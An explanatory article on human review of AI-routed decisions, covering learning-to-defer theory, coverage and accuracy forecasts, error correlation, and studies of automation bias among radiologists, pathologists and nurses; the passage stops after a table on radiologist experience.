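# Automation bias and selection effects in human review of AI-routed decisions

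## What does it mean for an AI to decide which cases people review?

In many fields an AI system now settles most of the cases in a stream of work, such as X-rays or uploaded posts, and people judge only the rest. Routing is the AI system's decision to settle a case itself or send it to a person. The router, which may be a simple rule or a trained model, makes that decision, and the cases it sends to people form the queue. Routing saves labour, and in principle it can also do better than either the AI or people working alone, because each can take the cases it handles better. Two difficulties recur in research on such systems. One is automation bias, people's tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. The other is selection effects, the differences between reviewed cases and cases in general that result from how the router chose them.

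*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that routes photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind set these cameras off so often that about seven pictures in ten contain no animal. Suppose one picture shows a few animals on the horizon. A set of AI models gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that an animal is present. If the score falls outside a band between two thresholds, the system accepts the AI's answer and nobody looks at the picture. Here the animals are so small that the score falls inside the band, so the system sends the picture to a person. That person sees the photograph and a range of options from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal". Depending on the design, a line of text may add that the AI deferred, what the AI predicted, or both. The person's answer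 becomes the system's answer.

The researchers set the thresholds by trying a grid of possible pairs on labelled pictures and looking for the most accurate pair that kept deferrals under a fixed limit. They chose to send 1% of pictures to people. On the pictures used for tuning, a single human labeller was right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect router, always picking whichever was right, would have reached 99.4%. For the human answers, that calculation used labels people had made earlier, with no router involved.

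### Who sees what

Medical screening is an obvious place to use a router that clears low-risk cases. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their time reading normal images. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which an AI tool filed low-risk exams as normal and the rest went to double reading with AI support. Compared with ordinary double reading, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%. The comparison is fairly clean because the trial ran the two strategies in parallel, according to the abstract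 on the site of the French Institut national du cancer. Radiologists using the AI strategy see about a third of the exams, and they know that the AI did not class any of them as low risk.

These systems divide the work between AI and people in different ways. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* covers systems that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays with no radiologist directly involved. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women in which the AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, so a person still read every exam. By contrast, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, cite content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out the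 plainly inappropriate posts and human moderators screen the rest.

An AI can also flag suspicious cases for extra review, which adds to people's work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output and a third resolved their disagreements. If they decided against recalling the woman but the AI tool had flagged the exam, it went to two or three senior readers, who saw the regions the AI had marked. The senior readers therefore saw an unusual mix of cases, made up entirely of exams that their colleagues had passed and the AI had flagged.

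The camera-trap router differs from both because it looks for uncertainty in either direction. This is called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and it means that the AI abstains when it is likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that the AI cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, sometimes because cases with the same features can belong to different classes. More training data will not necessarily help. Or a case may be novel, too unlike the training data for the AI's answer to be trusted. The difference probably matters a good deal to the reviewer, since an ambiguous image may be just as hard for a human, whereas a novel one, such as the output of a broken sensor, may be trivial. In both situations the AI has made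 no final decision, although the designer can still show the reviewer which way it was leaning.

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do any better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on the kind without pigment. A cautious model would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper therefore proposes learning to defer, in which a trained router compares the AI's chance of being right with the reviewer's. The reviewer then gets the cases where the router estimates that the person is more likely to be right, which are not necessarily the hardest ones. The person may have that advantage because of information the AI lacks, such as the result of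 an extra test.

### The ideal routing rule

Mozannar and Sontag state the rule that a perfect router of this last kind would follow. Send case $x$ to the reviewer when

$$P(M = Y \mid X = x) \;\ge\; \max_{y} P(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

and otherwise let the AI settle it. $X$ stands for the information the AI receives about a case, and $x$ is its value for this one, for instance the pixels of a particular X-ray. $Y$ is the true answer and $M$ is the reviewer's answer, so the left side is the probability that the reviewer is right, given $x$. On the right, $y$ runs through the possible answers, $P(Y = y \mid X = x)$ is the probability that answer $y$ is the true one, and the maximum picks out the most probable answer. An AI that gives its most probable answer is right with exactly that probability, provided its probabilities are accurate.

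Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia, so a diagnosis of pneumonia has a 70% chance of being right. The case should go to a reviewer who judges 80% of such X-rays correctly, but not to one who judges only 60% correctly, even if the AI's 70% confidence seems low.

The reasoning behind the rule is short. Exactly one party decides each case. The chance of error is one minus the left side if that party is the reviewer and one minus the right side if it is the AI, so picking the larger side for every case gives the fewest errors overall. Reviews also cost time and money. If a review costs $c$, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the reviewer has to be better by at least that much:

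$$P(M = Y \mid X = x) - c \;\ge\; \max_{y} P(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so designers take the right side from the AI's scores, which may be inaccurate, and estimate the left side from records of reviewers' past decisions.

When the AI model is simple, training it separately from the router can make the combined system less accurate. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone on all the cases, it handles neither group well. It is better to train it together with the router, so that it learns to handle the smaller group and the larger one goes to the expert. This classifier might do poorly in a test on all cases, even though it is the better one to combine with the expert.

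### Coverage and the threshold

A router usually gives each case a score and sends it to a person if the score is below a threshold, so raising the threshold sends more cases to people. In selective prediction, the score is the AI's confidence, often the probability of its top answer. A router that compares the AI with the reviewer can instead use the AI's confidence minus an estimate of the reviewer's.

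Coverage is the share of cases that the AI settles without a person. It was 99% for the camera-trap system and about 64% for the AI strategy in the Spanish mammography trial. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the designer chooses a target coverage, say 90%, and then finds the threshold that yields it on cases held out from training. About 10% of new cases should then go to people, but that share will drift if the new cases differ from the held-out ones.

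A designer can fix the share of cases the AI settles and minimise its error on them, or fix the acceptable error and maximise that share. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both options. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the second approach with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network got about 6.5% of the pictures wrong when it had to classify all of them. With a target of at most 5% error, it settled 96% of the test pictures and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it settled 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong.

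Those error rates cover only the pictures that the network kept. Rough arithmetic on the same figures suggests that, at the strictest setting, it would have been wrong on about a quarter of the pictures it gave up. People still have to label those pictures, so combined accuracy, the share of all cases that the AI and the reviewers get right, depends on how well the reviewers do on them.

### Counting errors

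Accuracy alone hides which kind of mistake someone makes. The counts below are invented, for one reader who judges 1,000 X-rays.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader calls it positive | 80 (found) | 45 (false alarms) | 125 |
| Reader calls it negative | 20 (misses) | 855 (correctly cleared) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A miss is a positive case that the reader judges negative, and a false alarm is a negative case that the reader judges positive. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the reader judges positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the reader judges negative, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive, here 10%. This reader's accuracy is 93.5%, but a reader who called every X-ray normal would be 90% accurate and miss every sick patient.

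Routing changes the prevalence among the cases people review, often by a lot. In the Spanish trial, radiologists read only about a third of exams under the AI strategy, and all the cancers found came from that third. They found around 20 cancers per 1,000 exams read, compared with 7.3 per 1,000 women screened.

Two terms describe mistakes caused by automation bias. A commission error means following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when a reviewer sees the message "no animal present", agrees, and overlooks the herd on the horizon. An omission error means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims an exam because the AI has marked nothing on it and overlooks a tumour. Both examples would go into the table as misses, because it records only the result of a mistake and not its cause.

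### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer predates most of machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and noise in the device can corrupt. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. In 1970 Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections, and later work on selective prediction generally starts from there. With a fixed loss $c$ for every rejection, the rule is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least $1 - c$, which is the ideal rule above with a reviewer who never errs.

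For a long time, the theory mostly dealt only with the model's decision to reject a case. Madras and colleagues extended it to include the person who receives the case, and proved that the older approach is the special case of theirs in which the reviewer does equally well on every example. They tested the method on simulated reviewers (one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent) because data on real decisions were hard to obtain. Minimising the system's errors directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag later added deferral to the network's list of possible answers and gave it credit for that answer only on training cases that the expert had judged correctly. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this easier objective leads to the ideal rule.

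In both formulations, the reviewer's answer depends on the case and whatever else the reviewer knows about it, but never on the router. Madras and colleagues call the reviewer a fixed black box. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, relax this assumption enough to let a reviewer tire over the day. Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier work assumes people behave the same inside a human-AI team as outside it, and Pesenti and colleagues dispute the related premise that people perform equally well whatever the router sends them. All expected gains from routing that are based on old human labels, including those for the camera-trap system, depend on reviewers judging routed cases as they would have judged them without the AI.

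## Why do separate accuracy scores mispredict the combined result?

Before launching a routed system, a designer usually has two test results, one for the AI and one for the reviewers. Turning them into a forecast takes one line of arithmetic. Let $c$ be coverage, $a_K$ the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $h_Q$ the reviewers' accuracy on the queue. Then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = c \, a_K + (1 - c)\, h_Q$$

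This weighted average holds for any system in which exactly one party decides each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) makes the same split for a single case. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, similarly define the loss from a decision as the AI's loss if it answers and the human's loss if it defers.

Forecasts go wrong because of the numbers people put into the formula, mostly the last one, $h_Q$. Designers can measure the AI's term fairly easily by running the AI and the router on labelled cases and counting the mistakes among the cases the AI keeps. To measure $h_Q$ properly, reviewers would have to work through a real queue inside a system that doesn't exist yet, so designers tend to borrow a figure. That figure may come from the wrong cases, typically a random sample of everything, or from the wrong conditions, like the old human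 labels used in the camera-trap forecast.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI receives 10,000 cases, keeps 9,000 of them and gets 98% of those right. It routes the other 1,000 to people, and it would have been right on only 60% of them. On a random sample of all cases, the reviewers score 95%. The designer therefore forecasts

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 97.7\%$$

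But the routed cases are harder than average. Reviewers who judge them without knowing about the AI get 75% right. The same reviewers get 70% right when they work inside the system. The table shows how this affects the combined result.

| | Correct among the 9,000 kept | Correct among the 1,000 routed | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (reviewers at 95%) | 8,820 | 950 | 97.7% |
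| Reviewers unaware of the AI (75%) | 8,820 | 750 | 95.7% |
| Reviewers inside the system (70%) | 8,820 | 700 | 95.2% |
| AI alone | 8,820 | 600 | 94.2% |
| Reviewers alone | 8,750 | 750 | 95.0% |

The forecast is 2.5 points too high. In terms of mistakes, the designer expected 230 and got 480.

Write $h_{\text{all}}$ for the reviewers' accuracy on a random sample and $h_{\text{unaware}}$ for their accuracy on the routed cases when they don't know about the AI. The forecast error then has two parts:

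$$\text{forecast} - \text{result} = \underbrace{(1-c)(h_{\text{all}} - h_{\text{unaware}})}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(1-c)(h_{\text{unaware}} - h_Q)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

In this example, selection lowers combined accuracy by 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 points, and changed behaviour lowers it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The two effects need different remedies, since a better routing rule might reduce the selection effect, while the behaviour effect depends on how people work with the AI. Separating them requires measuring reviewers' accuracy on routed cases when they don't know that an AI chose the cases, which neither of the designer's tests does.

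The system still beats both the AI alone and the reviewers alone, but its lead over the reviewers is only 20 cases in 10,000. Reviewers working alone would get 9,500 cases right, 750 of them in the queue and 8,750 among the cases that the AI keeps. The AI gets 8,820 of the cases it keeps right, a gain of 70. People judge the routed cases with or without the system, so routing can't produce any gain there over reviewers alone. In this example it produces a loss of 50, because reviewers judge those cases less well inside the system. The system may still be worthwhile, since it matches the reviewers' accuracy with a tenth of the reviewing. But it reduces errors only from 500 to 480, when the forecast was a reduction of more than half.

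The reviewers make 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases, but their overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show how many of those mistakes fall in the queue. Their accuracy on the queue could be anywhere from 50%, if all of them do, to 100%, if none do. Combined accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 93.2% to 98.2%, even before the reviewers' behaviour changes. The range of possible accuracy on the queue widens as coverage rises. At 95% coverage the queue would hold only 500 cases, and reviewers with the same overall accuracy could in principle get every one of them wrong, although each point of their accuracy on the queue would then matter less to the total.

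The AI's term can also introduce error. A designer who used the AI's accuracy on all cases, 94.2%, for the cases the AI keeps would forecast 94.3%. This is closer to the true result than the seemingly more careful forecast of 97.7%, but only because two mistakes partly cancel.

### Why hard cases collect in the queue

Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. An out-of-focus photograph, for example, is difficult for both to interpret. When the AI and the reviewers tend to fail on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and a router that sends reviewers the cases the AI finds difficult will also send them the cases they find difficult themselves.

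Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define the error correlation $\rho$ as the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the human is wrong about a case, and whether the AI is. If $e_H$ and $e_M$ are the human's and the AI's error rates, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho \sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\, e_M(1-e_M)}$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to their correlation.

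In the invented example, the reviewers are wrong on 5% of all cases and the AI on 5.8%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 29 cases in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on about 182, so the reviewers would err on 31% of the cases the AI gets wrong. A correlation that most people would call weak therefore greatly increases the number of shared errors when errors are rare. Because the AI's mistakes make up 40% of the queue but only 2% of the cases it keeps, this correlation alone would lower the reviewers' accuracy on the queue from 95% to about 85%. The calculation assumes that reviewers struggle more only where the AI would be wrong. In practice they probably also struggle where the AI's confidence is low but its answer is right, so the drop could well be larger.

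A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between human correctness and each model's correctness was between 0.26 and 0.34. The correlations between models were much higher, from 0.66 to 0.84. This supports keeping a human reviewer for such a task, because a second AI model would be more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

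Cases that AI models consistently get wrong can also be very hard for experts. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 neural networks (five designs, each on five splits of the data) to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. The networks misclassified the same images more often than chance would explain. The researchers then asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to judge 190 of these difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly.

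Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The dermatologists' agreement with the true labels was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones, which is barely better than chance. Their agreement with each other also fell, from 0.46 to 0.28 on a similar measure. Poor image quality explains part of this, as the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other defects.

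The size of that drop shouldn't be used directly in a forecast, because the study compares images that the networks consistently got wrong with images that they all got right. A real router selects cases by confidence, so its queue also includes cases that the AI would have got right. Wrong labels in the dataset could also account for some of the drop, because networks and dermatologists that judged a mislabeled image correctly would both be marked wrong.

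Selection can also raise reviewers' accuracy on the queue, perhaps above their overall score, if a learning-to-defer router sends them some cases that are easy for them. But the router has to identify where people do better than the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse this problem in terms of calibration. A predictor is calibrated for a given way of grouping cases if, within each group, the probability it assigns to an answer matches how often that answer is true. Calibration over large groups is easy to achieve but not very useful. A model that gives every patient a 10% chance of disease is calibrated for the whole population if 10% of patients are ill, but it can't tell one patient from another.

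A router provably needs to sort cases into groups fine enough to separate those where the human is better from those where the AI is better. An overall accuracy score puts all cases in a single group, so one score for the human and one for the AI can't guide a router. The groups must be finer when the human has more expertise, and no router can fully separate the cases when the human relies on information the system never receives. For example, a doctor may be nearly certain about a patient she has treated for years and guessing about another, but a router that receives only their X-rays has to treat both cases the same way if the images look similar.

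Routing also limits accuracy because it gives each case to just one party. *To Ask or Not to Ask* constructs an example in which the human and the machine each have a 50% chance of being right on every case, so no routing rule can do better than 50%. A predictor that combined the machine's signal with the human's information would be more accurate than either alone.

### Tuberculosis screening in Yichang

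Chest X-ray data from the Chinese city of Yichang illustrate how widely the possible results can range in practice. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI tool on X-rays taken between 2022 and 2024 at 39 hospitals and health centres, using one from each of 93,319 patients with symptoms. They compared the tool's output with the reports radiologists had written at the time. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients.

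The radiologists had suspected tuberculosis in 679 patients, and 70 of those had it. The AI flagged 13,515 images, including 229 of the 273 confirmed cases and all 70 that the radiologists had found. The researchers therefore propose a triage design in which radiologists read only the flagged images. This would cut the number of X-rays they read by 85.5%.

With so few positive cases, overall accuracy is no help in judging this design, and it makes more sense to apply the formula to the tuberculosis cases alone. The AI would wrongly clear 44 of them, so its own term is zero and only the reviewers' term is left:

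$$\text{share of cases found} = \frac{229}{273} \times s_Q$$

Here $s_Q$ is the radiologists' sensitivity on the queue, which contains 229 tuberculosis cases. If they recognise the same 70 as before, the system finds 25.6% of all cases, the same share they found without it. If they accept the AI's flag on all 229, it finds 83.9%. Jiang and colleagues report this range and can't narrow it, because the radiologists in their data never saw the AI's flags.

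The top of the range looks hard to reach. Radiologists would have to pick the 229 confirmed cases out of a queue with about 58 unconfirmed flags for each one. If they accepted every flag, 13,515 patients would need further tests, compared with the 679 the radiologists had suspected. Some of the unconfirmed flags may be real infections, since nobody followed up those patients, and the researchers believe the AI's flags are right more often than the 1.7% they could confirm. A stricter threshold would shorten the queue but miss more cases. The tool scores each image from 0 to 1, and the study used the manufacturer's threshold of 0.35. Only 4,618 images scored above 0.75, and these included 189 of the 273 confirmed cases, so with that threshold the system could find at most 69% of them.

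The bottom of the range is less certain than it looks because it assumes that radiologists would find the same 70 cases again. A radiologist who has just dismissed fifty flags in a row might dismiss the next one too quickly. But there is also good reason to expect better than 25.6%, because the original reports came from busy everyday practice, and the researchers counted a case as found only if the radiologist had named tuberculosis in the conclusion. Radiologists looking at a flagged image and asked specifically about tuberculosis would probably recognise more cases. A forecast based on the old reports could therefore be too pessimistic, even though they cover the right images, because they were written under different conditions.

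The AI's detection rate also depends on where the cases come from. The AI flagged 86.7% of the confirmed cases at township health centres but only 62.5% at county hospitals, perhaps because the hospitals see subtler disease. The study left out X-rays taken more than six months before the diagnosis was confirmed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases and made both the AI and the radiologists look more accurate than they are.

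### Strengths that did not combine

Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, even though a person and an AI with different strengths might be expected to do better together. The combination outperformed both in only about 30% of cases. These results don't necessarily apply to routing because, according to Nalisnick and colleagues, the person in the most common kind of human-AI team makes every decision with the AI's advice.

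Part of the explanation may be that the person and the AI rely on some of the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of AI advice depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and on how the person combines the two. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little information, but the radiologist may treat it as independent confirmation and become too confident. In the paper's model, a more capable AI can even make the team less accurate, so a higher test score for the AI doesn't guarantee a better combined result.

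A study of intensive-care cases by Morey, Rayo and Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, shows that an apparent advantage can disappear. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each looked at vital signs, laboratory results and other data for ten patients, and rated how concerned they were about each one. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, or both predictions and annotations.

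*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) measures performance by how well participants' concern separated emergencies from non-emergencies. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% presumably means that participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the non-emergencies, and a larger fall that they were more worried about the non-emergencies.

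Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better on every case. Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. But when those cases came with a misleading prediction, the participants mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though the annotated data sometimes contradicted it. A forecast based on separate scores would miss these errors because it would assume that the nurses still got those cases right.

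The exact percentages call for caution because most participants were students and the largest losses came with the worst predictions, which may be rare in a good system. The AI also advised on every patient in the assisted conditions and decided none of the cases itself. The study bears most directly on routing designs that show reviewers the AI's prediction. There, reviewers' accuracy may fall most on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the only ones where a reviewer can improve on its answer. In the invented example, the AI would be wrong on 400 of the 1,000 routed cases. If seeing the AI's prediction led reviewers to abandon a correct answer on 50 of those, or one in eight, that would account for the whole 0.5-point loss from changed behaviour.

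## When do reviewers follow a wrong AI verdict, and when do they resist a right one?

In the intensive-care study, people made mistakes by following misleading predictions. In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and kept a wrong answer although the AI had given them the right one. Which mistake does more damage depends largely on how often the AI is right about the cases in the review queue, which can be far less often than its overall accuracy suggests.

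Research on automation bias began in aviation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) traces the idea to Mosier and Skitka (1996) and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), who described people using automated advice as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. The distinction between omission and commission errors also comes from this early work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed complacency about automation and automation bias together, as problems of attention.

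### How routing changes the two errors

Reviewers can make a commission error, which means following a wrong AI verdict, only if they see a verdict. If the camera-trap system shows them only the photograph, the AI's answer can't mislead them, but it can if the system adds "no animal present" or a risk score. The designer therefore has a good deal of control over commission errors, although reviewers may also infer something from the fact that the AI sent them the case.

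Routing changes omission errors more. When people read every case with AI support, a reader can still find a tumour that the AI failed to mark. If the router clears the exam, no one reads it, so the tumour goes undetected however carefully reviewers work. The mistake also no longer counts as a reviewer's omission error.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme read 60 mammography exams without AI while a device tracked their eye movements. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, they read the same exams with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions and scored them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the exams and raised a false alarm in another 14.

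For the cancers the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. If a router had cleared all 14 exams, readers would have caught none of these cancers. But a router might have sent some of the exams to a reader, because an AI can miss a tumour and still mark healthy tissue elsewhere in the same exam. The reader can then make an omission error by checking the marked region, finding nothing wrong and only glancing at the rest of the image.

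### Do reviewers search less?

The eye-tracking data somewhat support the idea that people search less when an AI has already analysed the images. On exams where the AI had missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as linking the undetected tumours to reduced search effort.

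A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why readers found only about half as many of these cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. According to Hall, the researchers also found that search changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers could not have known when the AI was wrong, since an unmarked cancer and an unmarked healthy breast look the same on its display. The set contained only six exams that the AI had correctly left unmarked, so a similar change in search on those exams would have been hard to detect.

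Reviewers can search less and still be more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions searched a smaller part of the breast when they had AI support, and their accuracy improved. If the AI's marks are mostly right, they can direct attention to the right places, but searching less also makes it easier to miss a tumour elsewhere.

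The readers in the British experiment also rejected some of the AI's false alarms. On healthy exams that the AI had wrongly flagged, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these exams. Without AI, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall. With AI, only two did, although the tool displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

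Readers may also have become generally less willing to recall women in the second round, which would explain both results. They would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the AI had marked. The unaided round always came first, so the design can't rule this out. The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 test exams, far more often than a tool in ordinary screening would be.

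### When does a switch show automation bias?

A reviewer may give the same wrong answer as the AI without having followed it, because people and AI systems tend to fail on the same cases. The British readers missed about 29% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked alone, so the AI's influence does not explain all of the 61% they missed when they used it.

To separate the two, a researcher needs the reviewer's own first answer. When that answer differs from the AI's and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

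| Reviewer's first answer | AI's verdict | Reviewer switches | Reviewer keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Harmful switch | Wrong advice resisted |
| Wrong | Right | Helpful switch | Right advice rejected |

Many studies measure automation bias by the rate of harmful switches. A single harmful switch is little evidence of bias, because anyone who sensibly follows a reliable adviser will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so automation bias can be detected only over many cases.

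Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this approach with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test.

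In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 38 of these and did the reverse in 29. The researchers report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But that 7% is a share of all judgments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among judgments where a harmful switch was possible.

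On these counts, the AI's advice left the experts with nine fewer right answers overall. But it also brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% threshold, and a small change near that threshold can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

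Some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 24% one day might well say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. Collecting the first and final answers in the same sitting would give a better comparison, but committing to an answer first may change how people use the advice.

### Anchoring, time pressure and confidence

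Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Researchers often measure the pull of an adviser's number with the weight of advice. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely.

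Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The two counted almost equally, with weights of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still seemed to move them.

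These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Even if the experts had ignored the AI and judged each image afresh, their new estimates and the AI's would both tend towards the true value, so the model would still give the AI some weight. The same problem inflates the 0.74, because an expert whose first estimate was unusually far off would tend to do better on a second look even without the AI.

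Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, averaging is the best way to combine them. If the AI's typical error is half the expert's, its estimate should get a weight of 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which would usually be too little.

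The pathologists judged half the images with a ten-second countdown. The AI's weight in the model was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it, which fits the expectation that people rely more on an AI when they have less time to think. But harmful switches were equally common, at 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases and a wide spread in both conditions, that difference could well be chance. Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. A countdown on each image also isn't much like a normal working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

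Low confidence also seems to matter a little in this experiment. Experts who were surer of their first estimate moved slightly less towards the AI, and those with more years in the job also moved less. Experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more, but it isn't clear whether the confidence caused the reliance or the reverse, because experts have good reason to feel more confident when the AI agrees with their answer.

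Reviewers may also accept an AI's output because checking it takes effort. Psychologists first linked automation bias to multitasking, but it also occurs when people have a single task. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that the difficulty of verifying the output may be part of the cause. In their own task, counting the cells would settle most disagreements, but it takes too long for routine work. Review queues probably contain many similar cases, such as ambiguous images where the AI's verdict may take several minutes to check and only a second to accept. The pathology experiment didn't vary the effort of checking, so it can't show how much this matters.

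### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI verdicts, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

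| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

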